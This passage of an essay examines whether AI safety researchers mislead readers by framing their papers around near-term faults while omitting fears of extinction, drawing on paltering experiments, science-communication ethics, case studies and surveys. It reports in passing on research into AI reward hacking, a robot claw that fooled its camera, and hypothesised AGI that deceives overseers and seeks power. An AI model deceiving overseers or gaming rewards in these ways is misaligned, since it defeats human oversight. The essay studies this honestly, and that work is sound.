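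In another experiment, 80 students played the owners of a piece of land, and trained assistants played the buyers. The land was worth much more for commercial building than for housing, and every buyer planned to develop it commercially. When the owners asked whether that was the plan, some buyers admitted it and some claimed to be planning housing. Others paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

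| Buyer's answer | Lowest price owners would accept, on average | Owners who expected commercial development | Buyer's honesty, as owners rated it after learning the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The differences between the palter and the lie were small enough to be due to chance. Before the owners learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards they lost trust in both the liars and the palterers and became less willing to negotiate with either again.

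People also judge their own palters more kindly than others do. When 258 participants imagined the same car sale, those who played the paltering seller rated the seller's ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while those who played the buyer rated them at 2.5. In another experiment, with 255 people, those who had paltered in answer to a direct question judged themselves more harshly than those who had volunteered the same words.

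An AI safety researcher who reassures herself that every sentence in her paper is true may therefore misjudge how readers would react if they learned what she left out. She should also be more careful in conversation than in print. If a colleague at a conference asks why she studies reward hacking, and she makes a true remark about hospital software to hide her fear of extinction, the experiments suggest that people would judge her more harshly than if she had made the same remark in a lecture.

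The experiments are less informative about whether near-term framing does harm. The owners and buyers were dividing a fixed sum, whereas a professor and an author may both want someone to fix reward hacking. Rogers and colleagues also revealed the deception every time, and noted that they had not measured how often people discover such deception in real life.

### What scientists owe their audiences

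In *Framing Science* (2007), Nisbet and Mooney argued that scientists should present contested subjects such as climate change in ways that suit different audiences, because people filter what they hear and technical detail alone will not reach many of them. A frame simplifies a complex issue by emphasising some aspects of it, and connects it to things the audience cares about. On this view, framing is unavoidable because nobody can describe a subject without stressing something. The blog post *Science Policy Forum* (2007), a critical passage-by-passage reply to the essay, quotes Nisbet and Mooney's condition that scientists must frame "without misrepresenting scientific information".

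A climate scientist who talks about drought to farmers and about floods to insurers deceives neither group and teaches both something useful. A defender can say that Amodei and colleagues did the same when they wrote about confident errors for people who build speech recognisers.

The critic in *Science Policy Forum* was still waiting for evidence that framing worked better than stating the facts. In *Scientists Armed With Frames*, the science writer Carl Zimmer (2007) agreed with Nisbet and Mooney up to a point but asked what scientists were supposed to be framing for. His question is difficult for AI safety. The climate scientist leads both audiences to her own conclusion that the climate is changing, but a paper about a cleaning robot leads readers to conclude that programs game their rewards, which may leave them no closer to the author's main worry. The condition about scientific information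 doesn't solve this problem, because an author can describe every experiment accurately and still give a false impression of why she did it.

The philosopher Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, went further and denied that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out his argument before criticising it. John thought that people learn from scientific bodies by trusting that those bodies release only claims that meet scientific standards, and that such claims deserve belief. In his view, the speaker's private opinions don't matter, so a scientist can properly announce her panel's consensus even if she doubts it, but should not announce something she firmly believes if nobody has reviewed the evidence.

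John also thought openness can backfire because many people have an unrealistic idea of how science works. His main example was the 2009 release of climate scientists' emails, in which outsiders mistook ordinary private talk for fraud. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* adds that, on John's account, "merchants of doubt" can exploit such misunderstandings. He concluded that scientists may sometimes "well-lead" an audience, for example by giving a more precise figure than the evidence supports so that people accept a true conclusion.

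His point about unreviewed beliefs gives AI safety researchers a good defence. A researcher who is convinced that AI will probably cause extinction, but has no reviewed evidence for it, has a sound reason not to assert it in a scientific paper. But that reason doesn't justify leaving out her motive. She doesn't need evidence of a coming catastrophe to write that she studies a fault because she worries about much more capable systems, since she is reporting a fact about herself.

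Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, objected that well-leading works only if the audience doesn't know about it. A scientist can't say, "I am exaggerating my certainty so that you will believe the right thing." This reminded Moore of a 1961 survey suggesting that 90 per cent of doctors would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. He quoted the economist Dani Rodrik, who said economists discuss the drawbacks of trade agreements freely in seminars but hide their doubts in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". Moore added that well-leading is unlikely to help with people who are already suspicious, and may well harm the experts' credibility.

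Moore thought that the public could rely on intermediaries who aren't experts but learn enough to scrutinise the experts. During the AIDS epidemic, activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many other people trusted the activists' judgement. Machine learning professors are well placed to do something similar for students and officials who want to know whether to take AI risk seriously. They can't do it well if authors decide which parts of the case for AI risk they should hear.

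Figdor objected that John's account doesn't fit science journalists, who communicate science for a living and try to be sincere, transparent and honest. She also pointed out that people choose among competing sources, which suggests that a scientific body that shades the truth could lose its audience to a rival. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position and calls it paternalist. John's worry does have some support, however. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it. Its preferred remedy is to teach people that science is fallible, not to hide the bad news.

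John's argument fits AI safety papers poorly because it concerns people who know little about how science works, and machine learning researchers know a great deal. Hendrycks's wish to prevent "needless dismissiveness" resembles well-leading, because it assumes that readers would react badly to the truth. But "Unsolved Problems" did not exaggerate its evidence to persuade readers of extinction risk. John proposed that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which is making a poorly established claim because it would be beneficial for people to believe it. Papers that report real faults with suitable caution easily meet this standard, but it doesn't cover authors who are accurate about their evidence and misleading about their aims.

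*Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2022) defines hype as exaggerating the positive aspects of science, explicitly or implicitly, in ways that undermine the goals of science communication in a particular context. By this definition, an author would be hyping her work if she presented a study of reward hacking as essential to selling office robots while privately thinking it would do little for them. She would not be hyping it merely by saying nothing about extinction.

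Intemann acknowledged that judgements of hype depend partly on values, which makes the definition hard to apply when people disagree about the goal. Someone who thinks a research agenda exists to attract talented people will tolerate more enthusiasm than someone who uses it to divide a budget. The same sentence could be harmless in a lecture to students and hype in a grant application, so a critic has to say which goal the exaggeration undermined.

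### Four questions about a partial account

None of these positions is sufficient alone, but together they suggest four questions to ask about an author who states one aim and omits another.

1. Does she sincerely hold the aim she states? If not, she is lying about it.
2. Is the aim she leaves out relevant to the audience's decision? If not, her silence costs them nothing.
3. Could the audience readily find it? A reader can't allow for a motive that she has no reason to look for.
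4. Would the author be content for the audience to learn of it? If her plan would fail once they knew, she is relying on their ignorance.

An author who states an aim she doesn't hold is dishonest. If she does hold it but leaves out another aim, she misleads readers by selection when the omitted aim matters to their decision, they couldn't easily find it, and she would rather they didn't. Her statements are true, but she is using them to create a false belief. If she would gladly have told them about the other aim, she was careless and can correct the mistake by adding a sentence.

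An omitted aim is relevant if it affects how well a decision serves the audience's legitimate purpose. An author's fear of extinction is relevant to a professor choosing a field to support, but not to one checking a result. An aim isn't relevant merely because it would have changed someone's mind. A reviewer might reject a good experiment on learning that the applicant is religious, but the applicant has no duty to mention her religion.

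An author's feelings about exposure can also mislead, because a shameless author may not mind people learning that she tricked them, and an honest one may fear an unfair reaction. The question is useful mainly because authors can ask it of themselves before they publish, when nobody else knows the answer.

### A paper that announces its framing

"Concrete Problems" does well on all four questions. It gives a methodological reason for avoiding extreme scenarios, and there is no evidence that the reason was insincere. Its authors' interest in long-term risk would have mattered to some readers, such as students choosing a career, but the paper mentions that interest, so they presumably didn't mind readers knowing about it.

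A critic could still object that the paper disclosed an expected benefit but not how much its authors cared about it. A reader who learns that work on reward hacking may help in the long term doesn't learn whether this was a welcome extra or the main reason for doing the work. But the critic would first have to show that the long-term benefit was the main reason for at least one of the six authors. The paper also told readers enough that anyone who cared about the authors' motives could have asked.

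### An explanation for another audience

"Unsolved Problems" is a harder case, because Hendrycks and his co-author explained elsewhere that they had held back a full discussion of existential risk. The paper's stated aims may well have been sincere, but what it left out mattered to people using the agenda to choose a topic.

Readers could find part of it in the paper, which mentioned long-term risks. But the rest was on the forum, and anyone who chose a topic before the post appeared couldn't have found it there.

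It is less clear whether the authors were content for academics to know. They published the admission openly, which people seldom do when they have something to hide, but they had left the material out because they expected readers to react badly to it. They had no need to keep anyone ignorant if they thought a long discussion of extinction would bore readers or distract them from the technical problems. But if they thought academics would refuse to work on the problems once they knew, the paper's success depended partly on academics finding out late. The remark about receptiveness fits both explanations, and the two men may not have distinguished between them.

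The paper is therefore not a lie, and its hints about catastrophe make it hard to call outright deception. A fairer, narrower complaint is that some readers needed to know what the authors considered most important, and the authors gave a fuller answer to people who already agreed with them. That complaint applies only to those who made the choice or knew about it, and only part of the team wrote the post.

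### A proposal with a borrowed purpose

A hypothetical researcher wants to know whether an AI can tell when people are testing it. A road safety agency is offering $500,000 for work on preventing night-time accidents, so he applies, writing, "The purpose of this project is to reduce pedestrian deaths." His experiments involve a text-based agent in a simulated office and contain no cars, roads or pedestrians. He chose every part of the design before he heard of the agency.

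The applicant believes this claim is false but vouches for it by putting it in his application, so it is a lie by Saul's definition. His results may be true and may even help carmakers by accident, but the agency could have paid someone who was trying to help them.

A more careful applicant might avoid the lie by writing that many pedestrians die at night, and that better ways of detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems might one day save some of them. Both statements could be true, but the agency would still conclude, as he intended, that he had designed the project with pedestrians in mind. This is paltering, and it leaves the agency no better off than a lie would. His real aim is relevant to how the agency spends its money, but the application gives no hint of it, and he would be dismayed if the reviewers found out.

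A reviewer might catch him by noticing that the design makes no sense for road safety. But suppose he also hoped to reduce accidents, replaced the simulated office with a driving simulator, and tested whether his method could detect mistakes a car makes in the dark. Road safety would then be one of his real aims, and the agency would be getting work on the problem it cares about. He should still mention his other reason for doing the work if it affected the design.

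### Who should supply the motive

Some people in AI safety think authors should explain how their work relates to existential risk. One participant in an online discussion of alignment research argued that readers shouldn't have to infer the connection, because in academic machine learning it is the author's job to explain why anyone should care about a paper. A result might bear on existential risk in several ways, and a reader could easily guess the wrong one. The participant suggested that authors who found this hard to explain in the paper could do so in a separate blog post, and noted that some already did.

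A companion post suits a long argument that reviewers haven't asked for and can't easily judge. But it counts as disclosure only if readers of the paper have a reasonable chance of finding it, so the paper should link to it and the post should appear at about the same time. Some conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and a link to a personal blog would reveal them. In that case the authors can state the motive in a sentence of the submitted paper and add the link after acceptance.

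A sentence disclosing the researchers' motive should keep it separate from their findings. When Nisbet and Mooney presented their ideas about framing, a generally sympathetic commentator told the Columbia Journalism Review that they should distinguish more clearly between policies that the scientific community as a whole can support and those that scientists advocate as individuals. A paper on reward hacking could similarly state that some of the researchers study it because they fear a catastrophe from far more capable systems, and that the results don't depend on whether this fear is justified. It should say "some" because the team may include an engineer who only wants software that works.

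A hostile reviewer might mark down a sound paper for saying that concern about AI risk motivated it, and this would hurt a young researcher more than a famous one. She could reasonably leave the motive out of a narrow experimental paper, but state it on her website and tell anyone who asks. A research agenda that invites people to spend years on its problems calls for more openness.

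## Whether anyone was misled in practice

An author's selection of facts can be deceptive without deceiving anyone, because her readers may already know the aims she leaves out. Readers can also be misled by an author who states her aims, if they skip the page where she does so. A defender who says that nobody was deceived therefore needs evidence of what particular people believed and did.

Near-term framing has harmed a researcher, student, reviewer or funder if four things are true:

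1. They held a false belief about the authors' aims.
2. The framing caused that belief.
3. The belief changed a decision they made.
4. The decision left them worse off.

Suppose a student wants to make hospital software more reliable. In 2017 she reads a paper about cleaning robots and assumes that its authors want dependable machines for homes and workplaces. She turns down a medical imaging group to join their laboratory. Two years later the laboratory switches to studying agents that deceive their overseers. That research is no use to a hospital, so she has to start again elsewhere.

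She meets all four conditions, but a small change to the story could remove any one of them. If her supervisor had mentioned his fear of extinction at the interview, she would have had no false belief. If she had already assumed that all such research was for industry, and would have skipped a sentence saying otherwise, the paper would not have caused her mistake. She might have joined the laboratory anyway because it was in her home town. Or the training might have led to a better hospital job than the imaging group could offer, in which case she would have lost nothing, though she might still resent the secrecy.

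Someone can have a fair complaint without being harmed, as when a friend secretly reads her letters and nothing comes of it. So even if a defender showed that near-term framing had harmed nobody, that would not show that the people who used it behaved well.

False beliefs could also be common while harm was rare. Suppose 100 researchers take up distribution shift after reading a paper that barely mentions catastrophe, and 40 of them are wrong about its authors' aims. The paper caused the mistake in 20 of those cases. Five of the 20 would have chosen another topic if they had known, and two of those five are worse off for having chosen this one. These figures are invented, but they show that a survey could find widespread ignorance without establishing widespread harm. Defenders should not take too much comfort from this, since the same proportions among 1,500 researchers would leave 30 people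 with a real grievance.

### Why complaints might be missing

The best evidence would be testimony from researchers, students or funders who regretted a decision and could name the paper that led to it. The professor who felt tricked by the cleaning robot is invented, and the real critics mostly had other complaints. Dietterich questioned the incentives of organisations that raise money from donors who already fear extinction. The four AI researchers who wrote in Noema objected to the priority others gave to extinction. None of them described choosing a research topic because a paper had misled them.

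Leahy and Alfour came closer to showing that someone was misled when they reported that outsiders had told them most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. If Leahy and Alfour were right about what their colleagues privately believed, those outsiders were mistaken, and the colleagues' silence had misled them. But some of the colleagues they accused denied hiding anything, and the disagreement was about policy, not the purpose of a research paper. Leahy and Alfour also did not trace any politician's decision to the false belief.

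Christiano expected people who thought his anomaly detection research was work on self-driving cars to evaluate it wrongly. This is good evidence that an informed person thought the risk of misleading people was real, but it is an author's prediction and doesn't show that any reader was misled.

The people with the most reason to complain may keep quiet. A student needs references from the laboratory she would be accusing. A professor who complained would be admitting that she lent her name to a workshop without finding out what its organisers wanted. And anyone the framing still deceives does not yet know there is anything to complain about.

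How much silence would prove depends on these obstacles. Suppose near-term framing harmed 30 researchers, a third of them eventually learned the authors' aims, and one in ten of those wrote about it publicly. Each would have a 1-in-30 chance of complaining. If they acted independently, the chance that none of them complained would be

(29/30)³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

With 300 such researchers, the chance that none of them would complain is less than one in 20,000. Under these assumptions, a lack of complaints would be strong evidence against widespread harm but weak evidence against a few dozen cases. But if each person had only a 1-in-300 chance of complaining, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that none of the 300 would complain.

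A complaint would need checking too. A researcher who came to dislike AI safety in 2023 might sincerely believe that he would never have worked on the subject in 2017 had he known the motives behind it, even though he hardly thought about anyone's motives at the time. An email from that period in which he turned down another project because of the paper would be better evidence than his memory.

### A paper that reviewers recognised

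Some authors have brought the long-term argument to peer-reviewed machine learning conferences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argues that AGI trained like today's most capable models could become deceptive and seek power. The paper grew out of a 2022 online report of the same name. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the report openly describes itself as an introduction for people familiar with machine learning that "translates previous arguments about misalignment" into the context of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

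The 2022 preprint *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* included the sentence about losing human control over the world that an anonymous thread later mocked. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rejected the paper in 2023. The thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, quotes Ngo's explanation that although ICML allowed position papers, the authors had learned that their key concerns were too "speculative" and that the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

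A sympathetic blog review, *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, apparently describes the same decision. According to the review, the conference's reviewers liked the paper but the chair vetoed it as too speculative. Neither account comes from the conference.

If the accounts are right, the people judging the paper saw the long-term argument despite the technical vocabulary, and the chair rejected the paper because of it. This gives some support to Hendrycks and his co-author's remark about how receptive academics would be. It also supports the critic, because it suggests that being open about the danger could change a decision, which a critic must show to prove that staying silent had any benefit.

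But the chair apparently objected to the evidence for a claim, not to anyone's motive. A paper could report a careful experiment on reward hacking, say that fear of a catastrophe had prompted it, and still contain all the established technical work the chair wanted. The rejection is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if "Concrete Problems" had said more about why its authors cared.

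Hostile readers also recognised the old doctrine behind the technical language. One commenter in the thread thought the new vocabulary made it "more obvious, not less". Another suspected that the paper had got as far as it did because conferences reward papers that sound flashy. A third hoped that was why, because the "more ominous" possibility was that the reviewers had understood the paper and approved of it. These readers already knew the doctrine well enough to mock it, so they were much harder to mislead than a speech recognition engineer who had never heard of Bostrom.

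ICLR, another leading conference, published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* in 2024. The abstract of that version omits the sentence about human control, which was still in a preprint dated September 2023. The ICLR abstract still describes AGI systems that deceive people to get higher reward, pursue their own goals by "power-seeking strategies", and appear aligned when they are not. Readers could tell from this that the paper was about dangerous AI. A critic might see the omission as the researchers learning to hide the alarming part, but if so, they hid very little.

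The two decisions don't show how much the missing sentence mattered, because different people made them, the paper had gone through several revisions, and public discussion of AI had changed a great deal in between.

Supporters also discussed the tailoring in public. In the comments on *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, a LessWrong post connected with the paper, one reader preferred Ngo's earlier introduction but had come to think that good communication about existential risk would need many specialised introductions, each using a different community's methods. Another defended the paper because it came closer to concepts that researchers might investigate directly.

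The blog review shows that a reader given the whole argument can accept some parts and doubt others. The reviewer accepted the early evidence, such as a robot claw that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding it. The reviewer also accepted that a language model could generalise a goal, as when OpenAI's InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. But the reviewer was not convinced that an AI trained to run a company would develop ambitions large enough to threaten civilisation, and argued that a good father wants some resources for his children without having an insatiable desire for them.

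The same reviewer knew exactly what Ngo and his co-authors feared, but still wished they had been "more upfront about the theoretical bets" behind their conclusions. A paper can disclose its motive without disclosing every assumption, and a reader may need the assumptions more. But the reviewer already admired Ngo's work and was familiar with the debate, so the review can't show how easily an outsider would have followed the paper.

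### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Surveys can reach people who would never write a complaint, but the older ones mostly provide background. Field cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which the median forecast for human-level AI was 2060, and a much larger one by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned thousands of researchers who had published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Roughly 40 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents gave AI progress more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. By then, a large minority of the audience took the danger seriously enough that hearing about it would probably not have driven them away. The forecasts don't show what motives those researchers saw behind any particular paper.

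In his own survey, Field asked 111 people how well they knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, along with about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and some AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. The table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

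| Term | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of almost any goal to favour self-preservation and control | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
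| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting a category | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

All respondents had some familiarity with the eighth term, "machine learning algorithms". For instrumental convergence, 21 per cent knew the term fairly well or better. Field's abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, but some of the other respondents had heard of it too.

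A critic can use these numbers to argue that the technical framing leaves readers uninformed. Instrumental convergence is one of the main ideas in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and seven in ten academics hardly knew the term. Hendrycks and his colleagues avoided the word "AGI" and kept existential risk mostly implicit, so a reader who learned about AI safety from papers like theirs would end up much like Field's respondents, familiar with "alignment" but not with the reasons some people are frightened.

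A defender can use the survey results just as well. More than two fifths of the respondents were also unfamiliar with Markov random fields, and nobody suspects statisticians of hiding those. Researchers specialise, and most skip what they don't need. The survey also took place after AI extinction had been in the news for at least a year. If so many academics still didn't know the term, they hadn't learned it from open discussion of the danger, so their ignorance is weak evidence that earlier authors had kept it from them.

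People can also know about the fear without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. In the written answers that Field published, one person said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AI would develop consciousness "and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another wrote that the pressing risk was unethical corporations, not evil AI. These people may have a crude idea of what AI safety researchers fear, but nobody had hidden the fear from them.

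Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the relationships were modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

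The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone who thinks the danger is nonsense has little reason to read about it. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported Field's study. They knew the terms and were very worried. Their average agreement with the statement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. Adding a group like that to the sample would produce a correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

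The survey suggests how many researchers might have refused to help if authors had been more open. Only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and most thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If academics in 2016 had held similar views, an author who disclosed a fear of catastrophe would have lost some readers but probably not most. But people interested in safety may have been more likely to answer Field's survey, and opinions in 2016 may have been quite different.

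A survey would need a question about what people had read to distinguish concealment from lack of interest. People who learned about AI safety from "Concrete Problems" or "Unsolved Problems" should often be wrong about the authors' aims if concealment was the main cause, but should know more than everyone else if the cause was lack of interest. Field asked about terms and opinions, and Gates asked AI researchers what they thought of the arguments, so neither tested this.

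### Signing a letter for other reasons

A project can also attract people who know its main purpose and don't share it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the first signatories why they had signed.

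Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course while they were students at MIT, and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed 143 early signatories, including nearly all those connected with MIT, and received 37 contributions (about 26 per cent). They spoke to 21 people, all of whom read and approved how the paper represented them.

Almost none of the signatories who replied had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but signed because the prominent names on it could give it public influence. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything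 in a document like this, so "you weigh it up".

These signatories often worried about the present. Vardi expected fraudulent emails to become more common and more convincing. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about how technology companies treated their content moderators, and wanted the letter to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Joe Kwon studied how to make models behave as expected in novel situations, which is close to research on distribution shift. He would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the pause failed. James Koppel, who also signed, worried most about extinction.

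These signatories rejected the fear of extinction expressed in the letter, so they had noticed it. By the four conditions above, the letter did not mislead them about its authors' aims. Their answers also weaken the claim that people who dismiss extinction will refuse to cooperate with people who fear it. Critics need that claim to show that disclosure would have changed anything. The professor might have said of "Concrete Problems" what Rosman said of the letter.

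However, a person can sensibly put up with more disagreement when signing a letter, which takes a few minutes, than when choosing a research topic, which takes years. Struckman and Kupiec also pointed out that their sample excluded everyone who disagreed with the letter's caution or reasoning and didn't sign. People who rejected the letter because it discussed losing control would be better evidence of how much support openness loses.

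One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter and didn't accept all of it. If that person later found an unwelcome aim in a paragraph they had skipped, they would have been mistaken about the letter but could hardly blame the framing. The same goes for a professor who endorses a research agenda after reading only the abstract, at least if the paper states its aims where she could reasonably be expected to look.

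The letter may have misled people who never signed it. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the experts' signatures gave it credibility, while the public heard from only a few prominent signatories and grouped the rest together as supporters. A newspaper reader who saw hundreds of AI experts under a warning about uncontrollable machines might reasonably have concluded that they all expected such machines. Such a reader may have misunderstood the views of Vardi, who was not himself misled about the letter.

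Near-term framing could have a similar effect. Suppose 200 engineers attend an AI safety workshop because they want reliable medical software, and an official later concludes from the attendance that 200 engineers fear extinction. Even if every engineer knew what the organisers believed, the official would be wrong, and asking the engineers whether they felt deceived would not reveal this. If she changed a budget as a result, her mistake would harm people who had never seen the workshop's papers.

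The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is separate from the charge of deception. Vardi could want people to deal with "the clear and present danger" without thinking that anybody had lied to him. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the letter, which Struckman and Kupiec cite, combined the two charges in its title by calling the letter "misleading" and adding that it "ignores the real risks". But a letter can ignore a risk without hiding its authors' aims. Near-term framing draws attention to present failures, so the complaint about distraction fits it poorly, even if it misleads people about why the authors chose those failures. Figures showing that funding for research on present harms rose or fell after 2023 would help to assess the complaint about distraction, but not whether anyone was deceived.

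### After the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI scientists signed it, as did Dario Amodei, first author on "Concrete Problems" and by then head of the AI company Anthropic. His signature doesn't show his main motive for writing about cleaning robots seven years earlier, but it gave anyone who had relied on the paper good reason to wonder what that motive was.

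Since then, almost any machine learning researcher would have known that some people in AI safety fear extinction. Researchers can still be wrong about whether a particular author shares the fear, how much it matters to that author, or whether it affected the design of an experiment. A student joining a laboratory needs to know about that laboratory, and she learns little about it from a famous statement her supervisor didn't sign.

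The publicity also makes the absence of complaints more informative. In the earlier calculation, only a third of the 30 people harmed by the framing found out. If the events of 2023 alerted all 30 and each still had a one in ten chance of complaining, the chance of hearing no complaints would fall from 36 per cent to about 4 per cent. That assumes people were as ready to complain after six years as after one. By 2023 some would have finished their degrees and moved on, and others might have come to share the fear and no longer wish to complain, even though the framing had harmed them.

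An experiment could measure some of this directly. Researchers could randomly give machine learning academics one of two versions of a research agenda, identical except that one includes a sentence saying that some of its authors mainly feared a catastrophe. They could then ask each reader what the authors wanted, and whether the reader would work on one of the problems or support a workshop on them. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether leaving out the sentence created false beliefs and changed decisions. Finding out whether anyone ended up worse off would take years.

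The experiment would need to be much larger than Field's survey. If 60 per cent of academics would support the workshop without the sentence and 50 per cent with it, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At Field's response rate of about one in ten, they would have to email nearly 8,000 people. Even then, participants would be influenced by what they had heard since 2023, and many would guess the missing sentence. The result would be useful to someone writing a research agenda now, but it could not show what a reader of "Concrete Problems" would have done in 2016.
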